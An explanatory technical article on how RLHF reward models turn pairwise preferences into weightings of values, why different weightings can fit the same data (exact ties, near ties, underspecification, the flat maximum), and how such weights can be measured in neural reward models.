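# Reward models that agree on training preferences but weigh values differently

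## How a reward model turns preferences into a weighting of values

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person or another AI model has marked the better one. After training, it should give higher scores to responses that people would prefer. Developers then use the scores to train or steer the policy, the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

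People judge a response by several standards at once, such as how honest, kind or cautious it is. A reward model has to combine these qualities into a single score, and its weighting is how much each quality raises that score relative to the others. Many weightings can reproduce the same human choices about equally well. Two reward models may therefore agree on almost every pair in the training data but rank new responses differently, in which case policies trained on them will also behave differently.

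### Preference data

To collect preference data, a developer usually samples two responses to a prompt and asks a person to pick one. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, such as eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers generally reduce the answer to a binary label before training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The label shows only that one response was preferred to the other, and both may be wrong. AI models now supply some of the labels, but the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest systems is not public.

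The labels are noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable people may disagree. It gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident but false answer. Lambert adds that labellers can also favour flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting. Different people, or the same person on different days, can label the same pair differently, so the usual model assigns a probability to each choice.

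### The Bradley–Terry model

That model dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. An item three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, which can be any number, the rule becomes

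P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A score gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, a gap of two 88% and a gap of three 95%.

A reward model's prediction of which of two responses people will prefer depends only on the difference between the responses' scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt therefore changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and comparing scores across prompts is meaningless unless something else in the training fixes the constants.

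Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all the pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This quantity is the log loss. It is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores two points lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the model as a claim that human values are a single number. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if comparisons are the only evidence, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering they imply.

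### The score as a weighted sum

A reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model, its base model, which turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation. The usual design adds a "linear head", which multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this design formally. The last step is therefore a weighted sum, although the quantities being summed have no names.

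For the theory it helps to replace the nameless numbers with value-relevant features, that is, measurable properties of a response that bear on a value, such as how honest or how kind it is. With features f₁ to fₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ the score is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Whether neural reward models behave like this is an empirical question for later, but researchers have built preference models that do so by construction. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), a linear model scores responses on 50 properties described in plain English. When fitted to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave its largest positive weights to "includes educational content" (0.283) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206), and a weight of −0.215 to "implies a misunderstanding". When fitted to SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit, it gave its largest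 positive weight to conveying surprise (0.217). Few of these properties are moral values. The weighting covers whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, including layout.

Putting the weighted sum into the loss has a consequence on which much of the later argument depends. Write dᵢ for the difference between the chosen and the rejected response on feature i. The score gap is then w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ, and the loss is

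loss = −log σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

The likelihood depends on the features only through their differences within a pair. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write it in this form for a reward model whose features are fixed and known. If both responses in a pair are fully honest, the pair carries no information about the weight on honesty, however much the people who compared them care about honesty.

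The way the weights move during training follows from the same formula. On each pair, a step of gradient descent (the standard method of lowering a loss by small adjustments) changes weight i by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(gap)) × dᵢ

The first factor is the probability that the model gave to the response the person rejected, so surprising choices move the weights most. The second factor spreads the credit over every feature on which the two responses differ, in proportion to the difference, regardless of the person's actual reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student likes small classes or the liberal arts focus, rather than names early in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model on its own treats all the differences as equally plausible causes.

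### An example with two values

Suppose only two features matter, honesty and kindness. The people who supplied the preference data give each a weight of 0.5 and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Reward model A gives honesty a weight of 0.75 and kindness 0.25, and reward model B does the reverse.

Across pairs, the differences in honesty and in kindness between the first and second response each follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The correlation between the two differences is ρ (rho). When ρ is zero, knowing which response is more honest doesn't help predict which is kinder. When ρ is close to one, the more honest response is nearly always the kinder one as well. When ρ is negative, the more honest response tends to be less kind.

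Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine, and the ending does not work. In one pair of responses, the first explains this warmly and suggests a repair, while the second brusquely says the story is fine. The first scores 1.2 higher on honesty and 0.8 higher on kindness. In another pair, the first response says flatly that the ending fails, while the second praises the opening and doesn't mention the ending. The first scores 1 higher on honesty and 1 lower on kindness.

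| First response vs second | Honesty difference | Kindness difference | People: gap, chance of choosing the first | Model A: gap, predicted chance | Model B: gap, predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and accurate vs brusque and false | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0, 73% | 1.1, 75% | 0.9, 71% |
| Blunt and accurate vs warm and evasive | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0, 50% | 0.5, 62% | −0.5, 38% |

On the first pair, A and B both agree with the people, and it would take a large number of labels to tell 75% from 71%. On the second pair, A and B rank the responses in opposite orders, but the people are evenly split, so more labels on that pair would favour neither model.

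### Accuracy and log loss

Developers usually report a reward model's quality as its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one (a tie counts as half). Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score gap. Multiplying both of A's weights by ten makes every gap ten times larger but changes no signs, so the accuracy stays the same.

Enlarging the weights does change the log loss. On the first pair in the table, the enlarged version of A has a gap of 11 and predicts the people's usual choice with a probability above 99.99%. But people choose the other response 27% of the time, and each time they do, the original A has a loss of 1.39 and the enlarged version a loss of 11. Averaged over many such pairs, the loss is about 0.58 for the original and 3.0 for the enlarged version. Minimising log loss therefore determines the overall scale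 of the weights, which reflects how consistently people choose, while maximising accuracy does not.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares the accuracy of reward models with their calibration, meaning how well their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It uses the public benchmark RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model can do well on one measure and less well on the other.

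Two equally accurate reward models may differ in log loss merely because one is overconfident. Rescaling that model's rewards can remove this difference. A and B, however, differ in the relative weights they give to values, and rescaling leaves those weights unchanged.

### From scores to behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score, all without changing the policy. Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer. Sriraman and Block observe that multiplying a reward model by a positive constant doesn't change which response wins, so here too only the ranking matters. If the candidates for the short-story question are the blunt reply and the evasive one, best-of-n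 turns a preference of 62 to 38 into a certainty, always returning the blunt reply with A and the evasive one with B.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this can drive the policy into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximise

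average score − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability. The number λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

Lambert derives the best solution to this objective, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e raised to the power r/λ. Model A scores the blunt reply 0.5 higher than the evasive one. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either reply and λ is 0.1, the ideal policy trained on A favours the blunt reply by e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. The ideal policy trained on B favours the evasive reply by the same odds. If λ were 1, the odds would be only 1.6 to 1 either way. The scale of the weights matters here because doubling them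 all has the same effect as halving λ.

In practice, training may stop well short of the ideal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that progress is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², which is one reason developers commonly normalise scores before training.

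Reinforcement learning also changes which responses the reward model has to score. As the policy shifts, its responses become off-distribution, meaning that they differ from those in the reward model's training pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty can limit the harm by keeping the policy near its starting point, but does not directly correct the reward model's errors. In the two-value example, training pairs with a high ρ would contain few cases like the blunt and evasive replies, but a policy that had begun to trade kindness against honesty could produce them constantly.

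Suppose reward models A and B fit a set of preference data about equally well. Training will return only one weighting, which raises three questions. The first is which weighting it returns, and whether the learning algorithm or the base model determines this. The second is how often A and B would rank a pair of new responses in opposite orders, and on what kinds of prompts. The third is whether a developer could predict these disagreements from how little the accuracy or log loss on the training data worsens when the weights change.

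## Exact ties and near ties: why many weightings fit the same preferences

Two weightings can fit the same preference data equally well for different reasons. In an exact tie, both give the same probability to every choice, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. In a near tie, one weighting fits slightly better. In a sampling tie, the difference in fit may be large enough to matter, but the test set is too small to show it. Collecting more pairs can resolve a near tie or a sampling tie.

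### Exact ties

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) showed that comparisons identify a reward function only partially. When two reward functions imply the same preferences, "no amount of preference data can distinguish them".

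The best-known exact tie is between scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt. It is harmless because the constant doesn't affect behaviour. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, adding the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the difference between two responses' scores remains identifiable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reward becomes unique once the score of one reference response is known.

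Skalse and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same outcome in use, such as the same policy.

An exact tie between weightings of values can fail this test. Suppose that ρ is exactly one, so that the honesty difference and the kindness difference are equal in every training pair. If both equal d, the score gap is

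w₁d + w₂d = (w₁ + w₂)d

Only the sum of the weights affects the predictions on these training pairs. Reward model A (0.75 for honesty, 0.25 for kindness), reward model B (the reverse) and the people's own weighting (0.5 each) all have weights that sum to one, so they give identical probabilities to every choice in the pairs. Adding a million more pairs of this kind would not break the tie. On the short-story question, however, A still scores the blunt reply higher, and B the evasive one. With more features, an exact tie exists whenever the weights can be changed without changing the score gap of any training pair.

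Researchers in causal inference call the missing condition positivity, which means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. Complete answers usually need some length, so answers that are both complete and brief are rare in the data, which makes it hard to tell how much people care about each quality.

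Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also produced a near tie in real reward models. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another, which was written to provoke harmful behaviour. The experiment used a version with synthetic labels added by other researchers, so that each set also had judgments by the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward model designs that took the standard as an input. When the training data paired each standard only with its own set of prompts, all three did well on new examples of the same kind but scored just under 55% on prompts judged by the opposite standard, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of the missing combinations of prompts and standards.

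Another exact tie comes from how people choose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person who may not attend fully to the difference between two responses and may have a default choice. It proves that for any candidate reward and any degree of attention, some pattern of defaults would explain the observed choices equally well. For example, people who usually pick the warmer reply may value warmth, or they may be reading quickly and going by tone. The result is a worst case because it assumes no restrictions on attention or defaults. Without such restrictions, neither a larger reward model nor more labels would resolve the tie, because the missing information is about how people choose.

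Some randomness in people's choices reduces the ambiguity. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only an ordering, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the frequencies also reveal the size of each score gap, and therefore the scale of the weights. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind are less ambiguous than noiseless ones, though the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of each comparison. The scale can become ambiguous again when a reward model estimates both an average score for each response and how much people vary around it, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). Multiplying both quantities by the same number changes no predicted choice, so the paper's method needs two extra measurements for each response to determine them.

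### Near ties

When ρ is slightly below one, unlimited data would reveal the people's weighting, but the evidence builds up slowly. The score gap under model A differs from the gap under the people's weighting by 0.25 × (honesty difference − kindness difference). The variance of this quantity is 0.125 × (1 − ρ), and the expected difference in log loss is roughly proportional to this variance.

At ρ = 0.8, the people's weighting has a log loss only about 0.0026 per pair lower than A's, so after 1,000 pairs the data typically favour it over A by about 14 to 1. At ρ = 0.98, evidence that strong takes about 10,000 pairs, and at ρ = 1 no number of pairs is enough. A real reward model has to fit thousands of weights at once, and the features that compete with the intended ones are often trivial. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) lists keywords, flattery and length among the shortcuts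 that reward models learn, and attributes the problem partly to limited preference data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a near tie with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI responses rated on several qualities from 0 to 5. They computed the preference labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained the reward models on the text and the labels but not the ratings. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the models on new examples with the same correlation and on examples with a negative correlation.

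| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by less than two points on familiar data but by almost seven on the shifted data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have noticed little change. The correlation doesn't explain the whole difference between the two rows, because accuracy was already almost five points lower on the shifted data when the training correlation was zero. But the extra loss at higher correlations would be expected if the models became worse at separating the two qualities. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63, so the middle of the table is close to ordinary conditions.

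Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, because every combination of the two qualities still had some chance of appearing. More data would eventually have separated the two qualities.

### Sampling ties

A test set can hide a difference between two reward models even when the difference is real. If a model chooses correctly on 70% of 3,000 test pairs, the standard error of that figure is

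√(0.7 × 0.3 / 3,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The model's true accuracy could therefore easily be anywhere from 68.4% to 71.6%. If a developer tests a second model on a separate set of the same size, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.2 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is more accurate.

A paired comparison, in which both models score the same 3,000 pairs, is more precise. Pairs on which the models make the same prediction cancel out, so only the disagreements contribute to the uncertainty. If the models disagree on 5% of pairs, the standard error of the difference falls to about √(0.05 / 3,000), or 0.4 points. A paired comparison also shows whether two models with the same overall accuracy disagree on many individual pairs.

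### Underspecification and model multiplicity

The same problem occurs outside reward modelling. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may rely on different features and so behave differently on data from other distributions. Even if one of them works as intended, the procedure does not ensure that training will return it.

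D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the wrong behaviour fits the training data best. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so the best-fitting model had to use them. Similarly, if people preferred answers because they were longer, a reward model that rewards length would fit the data correctly, and every well-trained model would share the fault. If people instead chose answers for their quality, and the better answers also tended to be longer, some models may reward length and others quality.

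This suggests a practical test, which D'Amour and colleagues applied in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. They trained the same system several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, and compared the copies on stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. If a failure is structural, all the copies should do badly in the same way, but if the system is underspecified, their results should vary. The results varied in every application.

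Related research studies the Rashomon set, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines as the set of models whose error rate on a test set is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models in the set make conflicting predictions about individual cases. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" more broadly, for any difference in behaviour across the set that matters in context, and reports that models in the set often imply conflicting explanations of which features matter. Models A and B make conflicting predictions about some pairs and also imply different explanations of why people chose as they did.

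McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of examples.

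McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model that does this will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies. Most of the variation came from one of the test's six main categories, and performance was reasonably consistent in the other five. BERT is tiny by current standards and the task did not involve preferences, but the experiment shows that an arbitrary detail of training can settle a tie, with effects that ordinary testing misses.

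### The flat maximum

Psychologists studied ties between weightings long before neural networks became common. When predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements, they found that the exact weights often made little difference. This is called the flat maximum, because a plot of predictive success against the weights has a peak so broad that moving far from the best weights reduces success only slightly.

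In 1938, the statistician Samuel Wilks gave the first mathematical account of why different weightings can give the same predictions, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) summarises his theorem as saying that virtually any weighting gives the same predictions when there are enough positively correlated predictors. This is because every weighted sum with positive weights includes whatever the predictors have in common, and this shared part dominates as the number of predictors grows. For two sets of 50 weights drawn at random between 0 and 1, the weighted sums typically have a correlation of about 0.75 if the predictors are uncorrelated, and about 0.985 if each predictor has a correlation of 0.3 with every other.

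In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried random weights on real data. They fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so that better measurements always raised the prediction, but drew its size at random, repeating this 10,000 times for each dataset. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports that when they predicted the grades of 90 psychology students from ten measurements, the randomly weighted models had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. Equal weights reached 0.60 and the best-fitting weights 0.69, but the best-fitting weights were tested on the same students they were fitted to. On fresh data, fitted weights reached only 0.57, slightly worse than equal weights.

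The maximum was flatter in some studies than in others. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, scores computed with equal weights had a correlation of 0.34 with the later diagnosis, while those with fitted weights reached 0.46 and kept that advantage on new data. Dawes credits the term "flat maximum" to Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards.

Stillwell and Edwards (1979) report in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth derived the lowest possible correlation between an equally weighted sum and one with fitted weights in 1975. This minimum rises as the predictors become more correlated and falls as their number grows. Einhorn and Hogarth judged it to be high in most applications. They also observed that equal weights contain no estimation error.

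Wainer went further and argued that equal weights lose little even when the correct weights are known. His theorem concerns uncorrelated predictors, each scaled to a variance of one. Replacing a predictor's true weight β with another weight a then lowers the explained share of variance by (β − a)². Wainer assumed that the true weights were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, set them all to 0.5, and calculated an average loss of 1/96 per predictor. The correct average is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, because his integral omits the probability density. With two predictors, equal weights therefore lose about 4% of the variance on average rather than 2%. Stillwell and Edwards mention that Laughlin had found errors in Wainer's estimates by 1978, but they considered Wainer's conclusions tenable for prediction. Wainer's broader argument requires positively correlated predictors, and real choices often violate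 this condition, as other researchers soon objected.

Many psychologists saw the flat maximum as a nuisance because it kept them from telling which of several models described a person's judgment. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986), by Lovie and Lovie, argued that this "curse of insensitivity" could be useful because it lets a cheap, simple model replace an expensive one. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992) tested the idea on loans at ten credit unions in the southeastern United States. It averaged the weights of five credit unions' scoring models and applied this generic model to the other five. In every case, the generic model predicted almost as well as the credit union's own.

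A lender mainly wants to know who will repay, so it loses little by using any of the tied weightings. The choice matters more to the developer of a reward model, because the policy may produce responses unlike those in the preference data.

### How closely two weightings agree

The similarity between two weightings of two features can be calculated exactly. Let one weighting give the first feature a weight of a and the second 1 − a, and let the other use b and 1 − b. As in the running example, each feature difference has a variance of one, and the correlation between them is ρ. Multiplying out the two weighted sums gives their covariance:

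covariance = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + ρ[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The variance of the first sum is the same expression with b replaced by a:

variance = a² + (1 − a)² + 2ρa(1 − a)

The variance of the second sum follows the same way. The correlation between the sums is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. McClelland (1978) proves an equivalent formula in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*.

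If one of the weightings is equal, the formula simplifies to

correlation = √[(1 + ρ)/2] / √[1 − 2(1 − ρ)a(1 − a)]

The denominator reaches its maximum of one when a is 0 or 1, meaning that the other weighting ignores one feature entirely. The correlation therefore cannot fall below √[(1 + ρ)/2], which is at least √0.5, or 0.71, if ρ is zero or positive. McClelland adds that less extreme weightings correlate much more strongly with equal weights. With uncorrelated features, the correlation is 0.89 for weights in a ratio of three to one and 0.83 for five to one.

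Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a lower bound on the correlation between two weighted sums of any number of features, each with a variance of one. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, neither weighted sum can have a variance above one, so their correlation is at least as large as their covariance, provided the covariance isn't negative. When one sum weights all features equally, the covariance is a weighted average of the row averages of the features' correlation matrix, so it is at least as large as the smallest row average. For two features with correlation ρ, this gives a minimum of (1 + ρ)/2. The bound is 0.5 for uncorrelated features, which is looser than the exact minimum of 0.71, but it is much easier to extend to many features.

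These guarantees cover only comparisons with equal weights. Two lopsided weightings can differ much more from each other, since a model that scores only honesty and one that scores only kindness have a correlation of just ρ.

### The example at a correlation of 0.8

For models A and B, the formula gives a correlation of (3 + 5ρ)/(5 + 3ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this is 0.95.

Correlation can be converted into the share of pairs on which two models choose the same response. When the score gaps are normally distributed, each weighting corresponds to a direction in a plane, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions equals their correlation. The models disagree whenever a pair falls in one of the two wedges between their decision boundaries, so

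share of agreement = 1 − arccos(correlation)/π

where the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.95 sounds like near-identity, but it means that A and B agree on only about 89% of pairs. Each of them agrees with the people's weighting on about 95%. The weighting of 0.5 each lies between A and B, so they never both depart from it on the same pair. Wherever A ranks two responses differently from the people's weighting, B ranks them correctly, and vice versa.

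The table shows how this changes with ρ. In the last column, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so even the people's own weighting predicts only 75% of them.

| ρ | A and B: correlation | A and B: agreement | A or B with the people's weighting: agreement | Accuracy of A or B, a quarter of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 70% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 82% | 91% | 71% |
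| 0.8 | 0.95 | 89% | 95% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 95% | 97% | 74% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

At ρ = 0.8, A and B each score about 72%, and the people's weighting scores 75%. Without the flipped labels, the difference would be about five points. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves it, because on the pairs where A is wrong, A now counts as right a quarter of the time and the people's weighting counts as wrong equally often. Hand notes more generally that random label errors move the apparent odds closer to even and so flatten the surface that a model has to learn. A Rashomon set that allowed an accuracy loss of three points would include every weighting from A to B.

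Random flipping is equally likely to change easy and difficult choices, but the people in the example choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they are least consistent when two responses have similar scores. A's ranking errors also occur on these close pairs. At ρ = 0.8, the pairs that A ranks differently from the people's weighting have an average score gap of 0.1 under that weighting, and people pick the higher-scoring response about 52% of the time when the gap is that small. As a result, the people's weighting correctly predicts 66.8% of choices and A correctly predicts 66.5%.

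This makes the choice of test important. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a paired comparison of accuracy on 3,000 pairs would easily distinguish A from the people's weighting, since the gap of 2.6 points is about six standard errors. With Bradley–Terry choices, the gap on the same number of pairs is less than one standard error, and it would take about 32,000 pairs to reach two. Log loss needs only about 3,000 because it uses the predicted probabilities as well as the rankings. Neither measure would ever favour A over B, because the people's weighting lies exactly halfway between them, so both fit the choices equally well on average.

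## Whether a neural reward model has weights, and how to measure them

In the two-value example, each model's definition includes its weights on honesty and kindness. A neural reward model instead has a weight for each entry of its hidden representation (4,096 in a typical public model), and these entries have no labels such as "honesty".

Looking further inside the network doesn't solve the problem. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the scores of two public reward models into exact contributions from each network component, then swapped each component's activity between the preferred and rejected responses and measured how much the score moved. If the contributions showed what drives the score, ranking components by contribution would give the same order as ranking them by the effect of the swap. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the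 other. The second model, ArmoRM, computes 19 separate scores and combines them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so even its design has no single fixed weighting.

The claim that two neural reward models weigh values differently therefore has to be about how their scores respond to changes in the text.

### A definition based on changes in score

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute as the average change in score when a response gains the attribute and everything else about it stays the same. For value-relevant features, this becomes

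weight of feature i = average of (score with feature i raised by one unit − original score)

where the average runs over a stated set of responses and the other features stay fixed. For reward model A, the definition gives 0.75 for honesty on any set of responses. For a neural model, the answer can depend on the set. Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from responses that have it.

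Two reward models weigh values differently if the ratios between their weights differ on the same responses. The comparison uses ratios because the overall scale of the weights reflects how consistent the choices were. A ratio also depends on what counts as one unit of honesty or kindness, so a ratio of three to one means little on its own. Measuring both reward models with the same labels makes their ratios comparable.

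Measuring a feature's weight requires holding the other features fixed. If honest responses also tend to be kind, simply comparing the scores of more and less honest responses mixes the two effects. At ρ = 0.8, reward model A's score gap rises by an average of 0.95 for each unit of honesty difference (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) and by 0.85 for each unit of kindness difference, so A would appear to weigh the two almost equally.

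### Regressing scores on labelled features

Multiple regression is the standard way to separate such effects. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the 160,800 pairs in the preference dataset HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo first labelled every response for 19 features: the dataset's two intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant then scored the responses. Both had trained on the same three other datasets, but only the second had also trained on HH-RLHF.

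Finally, Revel and colleagues fitted the equation

score = constant for the pair + β₁ × feature 1 + … + β₁₉ × feature 19 + error

and called each coefficient β a "feature imprint". It estimates how many points a response gains by having the feature when the other labelled features stay the same. The constant absorbs whatever the two responses in a pair share, so the regression, like reward model training, learns only from differences within pairs. In 73% of the pairs, both responses had the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so those pairs carried no direct information about either.

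| Feature | Imprint without HH-RLHF | Imprint with HH-RLHF | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 94% | 90% |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 78% | 70% |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 32% | 27% |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 | 5% | 5% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 87% | 80% |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 | 96% | 94% |

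Most changes were in the expected direction. After training on HH-RLHF, harmlessness earned about twice as many points as helpfulness, and eloquence counted for less than before.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. People chose coherent and honest responses more often, yet both features have negative imprints in the model trained on those choices. The standard errors are about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, the negative coefficient for honesty doesn't establish that the model penalises it. Nearly all the responses had the "honest" label, and the coefficient measures the effect of honesty with helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence and the other features held constant. Honest responses that are no more helpful or coherent than dishonest ones may be unusual.

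### Probing for separate preferences

Another approach, probing, tests what information a reward model's hidden representation contains. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark with six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they froze the reward model and trained a small linear classifier to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless, from the hidden representation. They measured the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 new responses. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per task, and the hard version has three.

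No reward model ranked high on all six tasks. On the easy version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 91% for harmlessness and 70% for coherence, while UltraRM-13B scored 55% and 91%.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probing accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from two base models, on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. On every dimension, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate against its untrained self. However, the reward models differed mainly in base model and amount of data, and more data could improve every probe result and every policy at once. The correlations therefore don't show that each probe predicts its own aspect of behaviour.

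Probing also doesn't measure how much weight a reward model gives to a feature. Suppose a direction v in the hidden representation perfectly separates verbose responses from concise ones. Moving one step along v changes the score by w · v, where w is the weight vector of the last layer. This product can be positive, negative or zero however accurate the probe is, so the model may reward verbosity, penalize it or do neither.

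### When the measuring regression is flat too

Regression estimates weights, but the flat maximum implies that those estimates can be imprecise. If honesty and kindness nearly always occur together, the measured weights may be as uncertain as those the preference data were supposed to determine.

Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. For two features with correlation ρ, it equals 1/(1 − ρ²). The correlation multiplies each coefficient's standard error by the square root of this factor, or 1.7 at ρ = 0.8 and 5 at ρ = 0.98.

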